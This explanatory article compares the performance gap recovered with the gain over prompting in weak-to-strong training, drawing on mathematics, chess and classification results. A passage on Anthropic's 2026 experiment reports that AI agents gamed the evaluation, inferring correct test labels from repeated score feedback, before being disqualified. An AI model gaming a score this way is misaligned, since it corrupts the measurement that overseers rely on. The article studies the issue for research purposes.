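# When training on a weaker model's outputs leaves a strong model worse than prompting it

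## How a weak model's writing is used to train a stronger model

Weak-to-strong training means training a capable language model on a less capable model's outputs. The trained model usually ends up better than the model that produced those outputs. In some experiments, however, it scored lower than the original capable model did on the same test with a suitable prompt and no further training.

### Pretraining, prompting and fine-tuning

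A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for non-specialists, describes the first stage of training, called pretraining. Developers run trillions of tokens, most of them from the web, through the model and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its predictions) so that it gets better at predicting each next token. Because the material is so broad, the model can then do many tasks it wasn't specifically trained for.

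Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?". A base model may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, as if the text were a quiz sheet. An instruction-tuned model, which developers have trained further on pairs of requests and responses, replies that the capital is Paris. The base model has very probably learned this fact too, but the prompt does not bring it out. Prompting and fine-tuning are two ways to get a model to do things it can do but doesn't do by default.

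Prompting a model does not change its weights. In zero-shot prompting, the user describes the task and gives no worked examples. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI study that set the pattern for this research, used zero-shot prompts of about two sentences. In the prompt for a set of science questions, the researchers explained that a question and a proposed answer would follow, and asked for a 1 if the answer was correct and a 0 otherwise. Few-shot prompting adds a few solved examples to the prompt, five in that study. The strong model's score with only a prompt and unchanged weights is its *prompted baseline*. A careless prompt makes this baseline too low.

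Supervised fine-tuning does change the weights. The trainer collects prompts, attaches to each the response the model should give, and trains the model to predict those responses. As Lambert explains, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is the same as in pretraining, except that the trainer masks out the prompt so that only the response counts. For a prompt x and a response made of the tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, the loss is

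L = −[ log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) ]

where each P is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the response, given the prompt and the response so far. A token to which the model already gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss. A token at 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training therefore pushes hardest where the example departs from what the model would have written itself. Whether the response is right appears nowhere in the formula, and training on a wrong solution makes that solution more likely, just as training on a right one would.

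### The three-step experiment

When one model learns from another's outputs, the other is normally the stronger model, as in Lambert's definition of distillation. Researchers try the reverse because they worry about oversight. Companies steer their models largely by having people rate the models' behaviour, which works as long as people can tell good behaviour from bad. Burns and colleagues point out that if a model wrote a million lines of complicated code, nobody could reliably judge whether the code was safe to run or did what the user wanted. If people are going to supervise systems more capable than themselves, it would be useful to know beforehand what such supervision achieves.

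The 2023 study by Burns and colleagues tested this by analogy, with a small model standing in for human supervisors and a large model for a system more capable than they are. The setup works with any pair of models, and the researchers can check the outcome because they have the correct answers. They name two ways the analogy may make the results look too good. Future models may be very good at imitating people, and so may copy human mistakes more readily than today's large models copy those of small ones. Pretraining text also already shows people doing many of the test tasks well, which may make the large model's ability unusually easy to draw out.

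For a given task, the protocol has three steps.

1. **Make the weak supervisor.** The researchers fine-tune a small model on part of a dataset, using the correct answers. Its score on the test set is the *weak floor*. The small model then answers a second part of the dataset, which it has not trained on.
2. **Train the strong student.** They fine-tune a large model on the small model's answers to that second part, errors included, and test it.
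3. **Train the ceiling model.** They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its test score is the *strong ceiling*.

The standard measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − weak floor) / (strong ceiling − weak floor)

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 50%, the ceiling model 80% and the student 65%. The student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling model has a PGR of 1. PGR can also fall outside that range. For example, it is negative when the student scores below its supervisor.

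The ceiling is also an imperfect upper limit. Burns and colleagues describe it as everything the strong model knows about the task, but in practice it is the model's score after fine-tuning on one set of correct answers. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) defines it more narrowly, as the most the strong model can achieve with that set. On the hardest competition mathematics problems Yang and colleagues tested, a student trained by their method, without any correct answers, scored above the ceiling. PGR is also more sensitive to small changes in accuracy when the floor and ceiling are close. One percentage point of accuracy moves PGR by 0.17 when the floor is 12% and the ceiling is 18%, but by only 0.02 when they are 30% and 80%. Yang and colleagues found that differences in PGR between supervisors were uninformative, and mostly reported accuracy instead.

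Researchers still use the protocol. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine AI agents tried to raise PGR by finding better ways to do the second step. A model with half a billion parameters supervised one with four billion. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on judging chat responses. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days.

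The simplest version of the second step is *naive fine-tuning*, in which the student trains with the ordinary loss on everything the supervisor produced. What the student can learn depends heavily on the form of the supervisor's answers.

### Labels and written answers

Most of the 2023 evidence concerns labels. Burns and colleagues turned 22 language datasets into two-way classification tasks. A multiple-choice question, for example, became several pairs of question and proposed answer, each either right or wrong. They replaced the part of the model that scores every token in its vocabulary with one that had two outputs. The weak supervisor labelled each example with a single probability, such as 0.7 that the proposed answer is right. That number could be wrong, but it carried no writing style and it reflected the supervisor's uncertainty. A label of 0.55, for instance, trains the student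 only towards a nearly even split between right and wrong.

*Weak outputs* are text that the supervisor has written. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, each training example consists of a mathematics question, a chain of reasoning and a final answer, and the supervisor wrote both the reasoning and the answer. The loss has a term for every token, so a solution of 200 tokens provides 200 targets. Each target is one token from a vocabulary of typically 50,000 to 200,000, by Barolo's figures. Only a few of the targets concern the final answer. The student can also learn from the others which steps come first, which steps to skip, how to word and lay out the solution, and, from the token that marks the end of the response, how long to make it.

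Written text also doesn't show how uncertain the supervisor was. The supervisor may have given two continuations almost equal probability, but the training example contains only the one it produced. Naive fine-tuning on text loses this information, while some forms of distillation keep it by training the student to match a teacher model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary at each position.

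Chess was the only task in the 2023 study where the model generated its answer. The supervisor wrote out a move, and the student trained on that text. But a move is only a few characters long and comes with no reasoning, so the student could copy little from it besides the choice of move.

Yang and colleagues give a real example that shows how much more information a worked solution contains. Bob has 10 roommates, and John has five more than twice as many, so John has 2 × 10 + 5 = 25. The weak supervisor's entire solution was to add 5 to 10 and answer 15.

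Naive fine-tuning on this solution makes the wrong answer, 15, more likely. It also trains the student on the rest of the text, most of which is fine. The addition is correct, and the closing sentence states the answer in a good form. The mistake is that the solution leaves out the doubling, and a missing step has no token that could be marked as wrong. The student is therefore trained to imitate a solution that immediately adds the two numbers in the problem and stops after one line of work. If the supervisor had only labelled a proposed answer of 15 as correct, the student would have received one wrong label and no information about how to reach that answer.

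For comparison, Yang and colleagues show two solutions from a strong model that they had already improved with their own method. One doubles Bob's ten roommates and adds five. The other calls the number of Bob's roommates x and calculates 2x + 5. Both solutions take several sentences to reach 25.

A single bad example does little harm. But the grade-school part of that study used 7,000 training questions, and each student trained on solutions written by one supervisor, so any patterns in that supervisor's writing could recur throughout the set. Minimizing the loss makes the student more likely to reproduce these repeated patterns.

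The same text can also be used as worked examples in the strong model's prompt, which is called *weak few-shot prompting*. Yang and colleagues picked four of the weak supervisor's solutions at random, without knowing whether they were correct, and placed them before each new question. The prompt contains the same kind of flawed writing, but the strong model's weights don't change, so any bad influence lasts only as long as the prompt.

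Descriptions of this research sometimes blur the difference between training on labels and training on text. Anthropic's summary of its 2026 experiment describes the weak teacher as demonstrating ideal outputs to the strong model. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the same work by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that all three test tasks were two-way classification: which chat response is better, whether a mathematical solution is correct, and whether code is correct. A PGR of 0.97 on such a task is evidence about learning from weak labels, but it is little evidence about training a student on a weaker model's written reasoning. Fixes designed for labels do not necessarily work for text either. Yang and colleagues point out that the best-known fix from 2023, which rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, relies on a fixed set of labels and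 has no natural counterpart for open-ended text.

### The hope and the fear

Burns and colleagues hope that a strong model can outdo its weak supervisor because the supervisor does not have to teach it anything new. A model that can write complicated code, for example, should already have some internal grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. Weak supervision only has to indicate which task is wanted, and training then draws out an ability the model gained in pretraining. Lambert takes a similar view of light fine-tuning in general. He cites OLMoE, a small open model whose developers raised its average on popular benchmarks from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the pretraining as it was. He thinks this explanation breaks down for the very large training runs behind frontier models, but weak-to-strong experiments are far smaller than those.

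A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels may learn to imitate its supervisor, because the most direct way to reduce the loss is to predict the supervisor's answers. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student that fits the weak labels should end up as a perfect copy of its supervisor, with a PGR of zero. *Trust Functions* (2026) restates the concern in two parts. Errors in the labels can pass to the student unless the structure of the data allows the stronger model to correct them. The labels can also leave out aspects of the task that the weak teacher never represented. The "twice" that dropped out of the roommates problem looks, loosely, like an omission of that kind.

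Burns and colleagues found that students beat their supervisors in virtually every setting, across almost all combinations of model sizes. Apart from the chess puzzles, the settings were classification tasks, which consisted of the 22 language datasets and judgments about which of two chatbot responses people would prefer.

Both the hope and the fear are defined relative to the supervisor's score. Anthropic, too, describes the worst case as a strong model that is only as good as its weak teacher. But a large model may already do the task far better than a small one when prompted properly. Falling to the supervisor's level would make such a model much worse, and even a student that comfortably beats the supervisor may do worse than the strong model did when prompted. A positive PGR therefore doesn't establish that the student beat the prompted strong model.

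## The comparison with prompting that the standard score leaves out

To find out whether training made the strong model better or worse, researchers have to compare the student with the prompted baseline. The *gain over prompting* is the student's score minus the prompted baseline's score. When it is negative, the strong model would have scored higher with prompting alone.

### Two separate failures

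A student can have a negative PGR without a negative gain over prompting, and the other way round, as these invented scores show.

| Outcome | Weak floor | Prompted baseline | Strong ceiling | Student | PGR | Gain over prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats both | 30 | 60 | 80 | 70 | 0.80 | +10 |
| Loses to prompting only | 30 | 60 | 80 | 45 | 0.30 | −15 |
| Loses to both | 30 | 60 | 80 | 25 | −0.10 | −35 |
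| Loses to supervisor only | 30 | 20 | 80 | 25 | −0.10 | +5 |

The student that scores 45 has a PGR of 30%, which looks like a moderate success. But the strong model would have scored 60 with a prompt, so training lowered its score by 15 points. Two of the students score 25, and they have the same PGR because their floor and ceiling are the same. Compared with prompting, training lowered one student's score by 35 points and raised the other's by 5.

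The possible outcomes depend on whether the prompted baseline is above or below the weak floor. If the baseline is 60 and the floor is 30, any student that scores below its supervisor also scores below its baseline, but if the baseline is 20, a student can score below its supervisor and still improve. The baseline can easily be below the floor, because the protocol first fine-tunes the weak supervisor on correct answers, while the strong model has had no training on the task. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) illustrates this case with a strong model that starts at 60% accuracy, trains on the answers of a supervisor with 70% accuracy, and reaches 75%. If that student had stopped at 65%, its PGR would have been negative even though it had gained 5 points over prompting.

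One can also calculate a PGR for the prompted model. With a floor of 30, a baseline of 60 and a ceiling of 80, it is 30/50, or 0.60, so a student on that task needs a PGR above 0.60 to beat prompting. On a task where the prompted model is no better than the weak supervisor, any positive PGR beats prompting. A student with a PGR of 0.30 would therefore be clearly worse than the prompted model on the first task but clearly better on the second.

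### A second ratio, and when both break down

The gain over prompting can be turned into a ratio like PGR. The result is not a standard measure, and the name *gain ratio* is new here, but it needs only scores that a study should have anyway:

gain ratio = (student score − prompted baseline) / (strong ceiling − prompted baseline)

The gain ratio is the share of the improvement still possible after prompting that training on weak outputs achieves. For the four invented students, it is 0.50, −0.75, −1.75 and 0.08. If p is the prompted model's PGR, the gain ratio equals (PGR − p) / (1 − p), so anyone who knows p can convert between PGR and the gain ratio.

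PGR can be extreme when the gap between floor and ceiling is small. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, Guo and Yang (2024) had students generate their answers as text on three multiple-choice datasets and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. On GSM8K, with Mistral 7B supervising Llama 3 8B, the supervisor scored 11.6%, the ceiling model 12.6% and the naively trained student 9.2%. The student was 2.4 points below its supervisor, but its PGR was −2.43. On a dataset of ethical judgements, with a different pair of models, the student fell 11.8 points below its supervisor and had a PGR of −2.25. The PGR was slightly better even though the fall was nearly five times as large, because the floor and ceiling were about 5 points apart instead of 1.

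A ceiling below the supervisor's score is worse, because it reverses the sign of PGR. When Mistral 7B supervised Llama 3 8B on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense inference, the supervisor scored 89.4% and the ceiling model 89.1%. On the ethics data, they scored 89.4% and 86.5%. Guo and Yang noted that PGR is invalid in both cases and left it blank. If they had calculated it for HellaSwag, the naively trained student would have had a PGR of +9.3, even though it scored 86.6%, below both the supervisor and the ceiling model. Another student, trained only on questions where the supervisor's answers were consistent, scored 90.0%, above both, but its PGR would have been −2.

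The gain ratio has the same problem when the ceiling is close to the prompted baseline or below it. If the baseline is 82 and the ceiling is 80, a student that scores 76 is 6 points worse than prompting, but its gain ratio is +3. This case is realistic for capable models, because even fine-tuning on correct answers can leave a strong model no better than a good prompt does. The difference in points has no denominator, so it keeps its meaning in all these cases and is safer to report.

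Even the plain difference can't be calculated without a baseline score. Guo and Yang's results table for these scores has rows for the supervisor, the students and the ceiling model, but not for the untrained strong model. So although the table shows that the GSM8K student did worse than its supervisor, readers can't tell from it whether training hurt Llama 3 8B.

### Which comparison should count

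Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student outperforms a version of the strong model with no weak supervision. In their experiments, training GPT-3.5 Turbo on weaker models' answers often lowered its scores. There is a strong practical case for their criterion, because anyone who can train the strong model can normally also prompt it, at much lower cost. If the student does worse than the prompted model on a task, there is no reason to use it for that task, even if it far outperforms its supervisor.

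Somerstep and colleagues also write that the 2023 study by Burns and colleagues did not compare its students with the strong model before fine-tuning. This is true of the study's main results and of PGR itself, but Burns and colleagues did make the comparison in a prompting experiment on classification tasks and in an appendix on chess.

PGR is still worth measuring because researchers who study oversight want to know how far a student can surpass its supervisor, including on tasks where no prompt works. Burns and colleagues tested one such case with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier, and the students were models trained with a method called DINO, which uses images without category labels. These models can't follow written instructions to sort pictures into categories, so there is no prompted baseline. The students performed well above AlexNet, and comparing them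 with their supervisor is the natural way to describe that result.

A language model can also lack information that a task requires. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) built a test in which the preferred poem of each pair was always the one that mentioned the sun. A model told only to pick the better poem can't know this, and their method, which trains a model on labels it generates itself, did no better than chance. Unless someone writes the preference into the prompt, the model has to learn it from a supervisor's labels, so it makes sense to ask how much of the preference it learns from them.

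The same paper shows that the prompted baseline alone can be misleading. The researchers gave Llama 3 base models a highly optimized zero-shot prompt for judging whether a mathematical solution was correct, whether an answer was true, and which of two responses was more helpful and harmless. Accuracy was often no better than random guessing. Yet on the first two tasks, the self-labelling method matched the results of using correct labels, without any outside labels. The models were able to do these tasks, but the prompt failed to bring out that ability. A student trained on weak labels could easily beat such a baseline without learning much from its supervisor.

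So the two measures assess different things, and the gain over prompting is the one that shows whether training on weak outputs makes a strong model worse. "No weak supervision" describes the baseline slightly loosely, because it fits only zero-shot prompting. If the student beats a good zero-shot prompt, the weak outputs were useful. Weak few-shot prompting also uses the weak outputs, by putting them in the prompt, and needs no training. If it beats the student, the weak outputs may have been useful, but fine-tuning was the wrong way to use them.

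### The 2023 prompting experiment

Burns and colleagues suspected that PGRs might be high simply because a large model could already do many of the tasks with a simple prompt, so they ran their prompting experiment. They used base models of many sizes from the GPT-4 family and seven of their 22 classification datasets. One contained science questions, three concerned ethical judgement, and three tested reading comprehension and reasoning about everyday or social situations.

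The first comparison used only correct labels and tested zero-shot prompting, five-shot prompting and fine-tuning at each model size. Both kinds of prompting did poorly at most sizes but improved sharply for the larger models. For the largest, five-shot prompting was competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks.

Then they put the weak supervisor's labels into the five-shot prompts. Scores were lower than with correct labels, and better supervisors gave better results. Small students did worse with this weak few-shot prompting than after naive fine-tuning on weak labels, but the largest students did as well or better with prompting.

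On these seven tasks, the largest students gained roughly nothing from naive fine-tuning over weak few-shot prompting, and sometimes did worse. Across all 22 datasets, the same paper reports PGRs often above 0.5 for the largest students. The sets of tasks differ, but the contrast shows how a student can have a fairly high PGR and still gain nothing over prompting. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss, the study's best-known fix for weak labels, still generally did better than weak few-shot prompting, so the result counts against naive fine-tuning in particular.

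The comparison was rough. Each prompt contained five weak labels, while fine-tuning used weak labels for half of a dataset. Each task had one simple prompt, and a better one might have raised the baseline. Burns and colleagues called the comparison an initial experiment. They plotted averages over the seven tasks, which can hide a task where one method did much worse than the other.

The chess results are more relevant to training on weak outputs, because the students had to write out a move. The students trained on the supervisors' answers to 50,000 puzzles and were tested on another 5,000. In the zero-shot condition, the model continued the list of moves that led to the position, written in the same notation as the chess games in its pretraining data. In some cases, students with much weaker supervisors scored below a zero-shot model of the same size. PGR was close to zero with the smallest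 supervisors, which suggests a lack of progress but doesn't show that training left the students worse than prompting.

The gain over prompting can also vary within one test set. In a related chess test, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct moves for easy puzzles only. The models improved on their zero-shot scores on average, but not on the hard puzzles. The average can therefore rise without any gain on the hard problems, which matter most for oversight.

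### Tasks the model has already seen

Burns and colleagues did not think their prompting results would carry over to much stronger future models. The pretraining data very likely contained simple science questions like those in their test, but skills beyond human level may never appear in pretraining text, and a model might have them only in a form that is harder to bring out. They conjectured that overlap between pretraining data and test tasks helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because a prompt works best when it resembles the pretraining text. If so, prompted baselines today are higher, relative to fine-tuning, than they would be on superhuman tasks. They left testing this conjecture to future work.

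The objection is probably stronger for generated text. Web pages rarely contain requests to judge a proposed answer with a 1 or 0, but they often contain worked solutions to school mathematics problems, explanations, and programs with comments. A few-shot prompt made of worked solutions looks much like a textbook page, so the base model only has to continue it. The chess baseline benefited in the same way, and Burns and colleagues say that pretraining on chess games made zero-shot evaluation a strong baseline. The model may also have memorized some of the test problems.

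A loss still counts even if the strong model saw similar problems in pretraining. If the model scores 60 with a prompt and 45 after training on weak outputs, training has made it worse at that test. The student had the same pretraining as the prompted model, so it had the same chance to benefit from any overlap, and training prevented it from doing so. The overlap does affect how to interpret the lost 15 points, which could reflect worse reasoning or poorer recall of solutions the model had read. It also limits how far the result generalizes. A loss on school mathematics is good evidence about tasks that today's models already know from pretraining, but much weaker evidence about skills that don't appear in pretraining text. Testing on problems written after the strong model's pretraining data was collected would help address memorization, but it wouldn't remove the advantage that prompting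 gets from a familiar type of text.

### What a fair prompted baseline requires

The gain over prompting depends on which prompted score is used as the baseline. Llama 2 70B, for example, scored 18, 56 or 64 points in mathematics depending on how it was prompted, and the choice of score can turn a large gain into a large loss.

The prompt should give the strong model the same information that training gives the student. A student trained on weak outputs sees the questions and the supervisor's answers, and weak few-shot prompting uses the same material. Putting five correct solutions in the prompt would give the baseline information the student never had, while leaving out a plain description of the task would make the baseline too low. When Somerstep and colleagues trained a model to speak like a pirate, they didn't instruct the unchanged strong model to do so, so its style score doesn't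 show what a one-line request would have achieved.

Since no single prompt matches training exactly, it's best to report results for several. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) has a useful set for judging whether statements are true. One prompt was zero-shot. Another contained examples with random labels, which show the model the task's format but give no information about the right answers. A third used labels the model had produced itself over several rounds, and a fourth used correct labels, as a ceiling. For tasks with written answers, the strong model's own earlier solutions could show the format without adding information from the supervisor or an answer key.

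The answer format has to match as well. A program usually marks the answers, and it looks for the final answer in a particular place, such as inside a box command. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines how much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning, a different kind of training, comes from answer format. In a pilot test with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, one prompt asked for a letter in a box. In 45% of its outputs, the base model gave no answer that the marking program could read. Most of the measured gain after training therefore came from the model giving a readable answer more often.

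Unreadable outputs could reverse a comparison, as the invented student with 45 points shows. Suppose the prompted model solves 60% of the problems, but 45% of its outputs are unreadable, at the same rate for right and wrong answers. Only 55% of its right answers are counted, so its recorded score is 33. The student has learned from weak outputs where to put its answer, and all its outputs are readable. The recorded scores put the student 12 points ahead of the prompted model, though it is actually 15 points worse at solving the problems.

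Losses of this kind have gone unnoticed in published work on reinforcement learning. *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims* reports that several papers gave scores for the original model that were too low, and that in several cases the trained model was worse than the original when the original was evaluated correctly. The fixes were ordinary: the right answer format, better answer extraction, the recommended sampling temperature (which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token) and few-shot prompts. Researchers have to apply the same fixes to the trained model, because better extraction might raise both scores and leave the gain intact.

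Wording can matter a great deal even when the format is fine. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a prompt it calls spurious improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 19.4% on a set of 500 mathematics problems compared with the default prompt. If researchers test only one prompt, they can't tell whether a low score comes from a weak model or an unlucky wording. If they try many prompts and keep the one with the best test score, they overestimate the model, because part of that score is luck. They should choose the prompt on separate questions, or by some rule that doesn't need correct answers, and then report how much the scores vary between prompts.

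The prompted model and the student must be sampled the same way, so if one is scored on its most common answer out of twenty attempts, the other must be too. Any limit on answer length should also be the same for both, or high enough not to matter, because the prompted model may reach it, while a student trained on a weak supervisor's short solutions rarely will.

Finally, both scores need error bars. A model that scores 60% on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), about 2.2 percentage points, so its score could be 4 points off because of the choice of questions alone. Comparing the models question by question usually reduces the uncertainty in the difference, because they tend to get the same questions wrong. The result would also change with another training run or different examples in the prompt, and the only way to measure by how much is to repeat the training and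 the prompting several times.

All this applies to two-way classification, but it matters more for generated text. In classification, researchers can compare the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no", as Canavan and colleagues did. The model then always gives an answer, and guessing scores about 50% on balanced data. With written solutions, a model that can solve the problem may still score zero. It may leave out the final line, reach the length limit, or finish the solution and continue with a new question, as base models do. Naive fine-tuning on weak outputs fixes many of these faults, whatever its effect on the reasoning, so a carelessly prompted baseline makes training on weak text look better than it is.

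### PGR in a 2026 experiment

Anthropic's April 2026 experiment with nine AI agents is an example of how researchers now report such results. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.97 on judging chat responses. On two tasks for which the agents had not developed it, the same method reached 0.94 for judging mathematical solutions and 0.47 for judging code. In all three tasks, the weak teacher provided labels rather than demonstrations.

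Wen and colleagues' technical account includes an untrained, zero-shot baseline, which used a highly optimized prompt that Anthropic had already used for its own base models. They show the result in a chart of baseline PGRs but give no separate number for it in the text, only a figure of about 0.2 for most baselines. They list no few-shot baseline that uses the weak teacher's labels. The agents were free to try in-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, but this mostly failed with models this small.

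The missing prompted score hardly matters for the PGR of 0.97. The student almost matched the ceiling model, so a prompted model would have had to do about as well as the ceiling or better to beat it. The 0.47 on code is harder to interpret, since a prompted model with a PGR of 0.5 would have done better. A prompted score that high seems unlikely, because Wen and colleagues note that the strong model's zero-shot predictions were much weaker on code than on mathematics. The agents' second-best method relied heavily on those predictions, and Anthropic reports that it reached a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code.

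The agents also showed the problem with tuning a method on test answers. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and got a PGR back each time, so some worked out correct labels by changing one prediction and checking whether the PGR rose or fell. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. A person who keeps rewording a prompt until the test score rises is also using information from the test labels, but gets it more slowly.

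The method did not carry over to Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. On a dataset of preferences about helpful chat responses, the best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. In Anthropic's summary, this was the agents' most effective method, but in the technical account it is one of the top-performing ideas, with a PGR of 0.78 rather than 0.97. It combines the weak labels with the untrained strong model's own preferences, which Wen and colleagues found too faint to correct the labels. They suspect this was because they made the model choose between A and B in a single token, without reasoning first.

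## Llama 2 70B trained on small models' mathematics solutions

The clearest documented loss comes from mathematics experiments that Yang and colleagues published in July 2024. Their strong model was Llama 2 70B, a base model that Meta had released a year earlier. The model is now far out of date, and the two mathematics tests they used are easy for current models. The study is still useful because it gives scores for the same strong model after naive fine-tuning and under several prompts.

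### Design

The weak supervisors were Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The questions came from GSM8K, the grade-school set, and MATH, which has harder competition problems. The researchers followed the three-step protocol and split each training set in two, so that the supervisor and Llama 2 70B trained on different questions. Each half contained 7,000 questions for GSM8K and 6,000 for MATH. GSM8K has only 7,473 training questions, so the researchers added similar problems from another project to fill both halves. The test sets had 1,319 problems for GSM8K and 500 for MATH.

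Training updated all of the supervisors' weights. Llama 2 70B and the ceiling model were trained with LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones.

The table gives the results of naive fine-tuning as percentages of test problems solved. The ceilings and some of the MATH scores were calculated from the PGRs that Yang and colleagues report.

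| Test | Weak supervisor | Weak floor | Student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma 2B | 25.17 | 29.04 | 71.95 | 0.08 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 7B | 33.81 | 42.38 | 71.95 | 0.22 |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | 59.51 | 61.33 | 71.95 | 0.15 |
| MATH | Llama 2 7B | 4.4 | 5.8 | 17.8 | 0.10 |
| MATH | Gemma 2B | 11.6 | 10.0 | 17.8 | −0.26 |
| MATH | Mistral 7B | 13.6 | 14.4 | 17.8 | 0.19 |

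### A PGR of 0.08 and a loss of 27 points

Take Gemma 2B on GSM8K. The supervisor scored 25.17%, the student 29.04%, and the reported PGR was 8.27%. These numbers determine the ceiling:

0.0827 = (29.04 − 25.17) / (ceiling − 25.17)

The gap between floor and ceiling is therefore 3.87 / 0.0827, or about 46.8 points, which puts the ceiling at about 72%. The same calculation gives 71.95% for each of the other two supervisors.

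By the usual measure, this experiment was a slight success. The student solved 51 more test problems than its supervisor and recovered about a twelfth of the gap. But with four of Gemma's solutions in the prompt and no training at all, Llama 2 70B scored 56.48%. The gain over prompting is −27.44 points, which means that the student solved 362 fewer problems than the prompted model. The gain ratio is

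(29.04 − 56.48) / (71.95 − 56.48) = −1.77

Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B on correct solutions raised its score to about 15 points above the prompted baseline, while fine-tuning it on Gemma's solutions left it about 27 points below. The performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.67 for the prompted model and 0.08 for the model fine-tuned on Gemma's solutions.

Sampling error can't explain the 27-point loss. With 1,319 test problems, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points, so the loss is more than 14 standard errors. Another training run or another random draw of four examples would change the figures, perhaps by several points, but either is very unlikely to account for the whole loss.

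The ceiling model was trained on the same questions with the same method, and it scored well above the prompted model. So this kind of fine-tuning does not always damage Llama 2 70B, and the harm must come from something in Gemma's solutions.

But the prompt also contained Gemma's solutions. Gemma solved a quarter of the test problems. If it did about as well on the training questions, more than 5,000 of the 7,000 solutions in the training set had wrong answers, as did an average of three of the four examples in the prompt. The two methods used solutions of the same quality, and Llama 2 70B scored nearly twice as high when prompted with them as when trained on them.

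On GSM8K, the student's score also depended heavily on its supervisor. Llama 2 70B scored 29% with Gemma as its supervisor, 42% with Llama 2 7B and 61% with Mistral 7B, never more than 9 points above the supervisor's own score. Prompting it with Gemma's examples had produced 56.48%, which is about 14 points above its score with Llama 2 7B as supervisor and 5 points below its score with Mistral. This comparison is rough because examples from those two supervisors might have given a different prompted score. Mistral 7B scored 59.51% on its own after its training on correct solutions, so on this test it was smaller than Llama 2 70B but not weaker.

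### The same student against other prompts

Yang and colleagues also tested Llama 2 70B with two zero-shot prompts. One gave the question followed by the word "Answer", and the other added "Let's think step by step". In both cases, a second prompt then asked for the final answer in a form the marking program could read. They also tried more carefully selected examples in place of the random ones. Llama 2 70B scored 29.04% after training on Gemma's solutions, and whether that is worse than prompting depends on which prompting score is used as the baseline.

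| Prompt for Llama 2 70B | Prompted baseline | Gain over prompting | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, question only | 12.36 | +16.68 | 0.28 |
| Zero-shot, step by step | 18.35 | +10.69 | 0.20 |
| Weak few-shot, random examples | 56.48 | −27.44 | −1.77 |
| Weak few-shot, selected examples | 64.06 | −35.02 | −4.44 |

Somerstep and colleagues' criterion is whether the student beats the strong model without any weak supervision. The student beats the zero-shot prompts by 11 to 17 points, so Gemma's solutions clearly had some value. But putting four of them in a prompt raised the score by 38 points over the better zero-shot prompt, while training on all 7,000 raised it by 11. Anyone who could have trained this student could also have used the four-example prompt, so the score with random examples is the right baseline for deciding whether to train.

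The zero-shot scores are probably a poor guide to what Llama 2 70B could do in mathematics. Yang and colleagues left them out of their main results because they were so much lower than the few-shot scores, and took them as a sign that the model was not yet showing its abilities. The four mostly wrong solutions in the prompt can't have taught the model much arithmetic. They more likely showed a base model what kind of text should follow a question, though the experiment doesn't separate that effect from any help with the mathematics.

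Using 64.06% as the baseline would make the loss even larger, but this score is less secure because, unlike the score from random examples, it depends on knowing which examples work well. The researchers treated finding such examples without correct answers as outside the scope of their paper. The better prompt made the loss about 8 points larger, but the gain ratio became two and a half times as large, mainly because the higher baseline is only 8 points below the ceiling.

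### The negative PGR on MATH

Yang and colleagues cite a different result to argue that naive fine-tuning is inadequate for reasoning. On MATH, the student trained on Gemma's solutions scored 10.0%, below Gemma's own 11.6%, for a PGR of −25.81%. They conclude that a method that worked for classification, chess and preference judgments falls short on intricate reasoning, especially on difficult problems.

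This result is much weaker evidence than the loss on GSM8K. The student solved 50 of the 500 problems and the supervisor solved 58, a difference of 1.6 percentage points with a standard error of about 2. A problem-by-problem comparison could be more sensitive, because both models were tested on the same problems. But the eight-problem difference would be significant at the 5% level only if the models had different outcomes on no more than about a dozen problems, which would require them to solve almost exactly the same ones.

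The PGR of −25.81% (−8/31) makes an eight-problem difference look large because the floor and the ceiling are only 31 problems, or 6.2 points, apart. The two positive PGRs on MATH also come from small differences, because the students of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B beat their supervisors by only seven and four problems, respectively.

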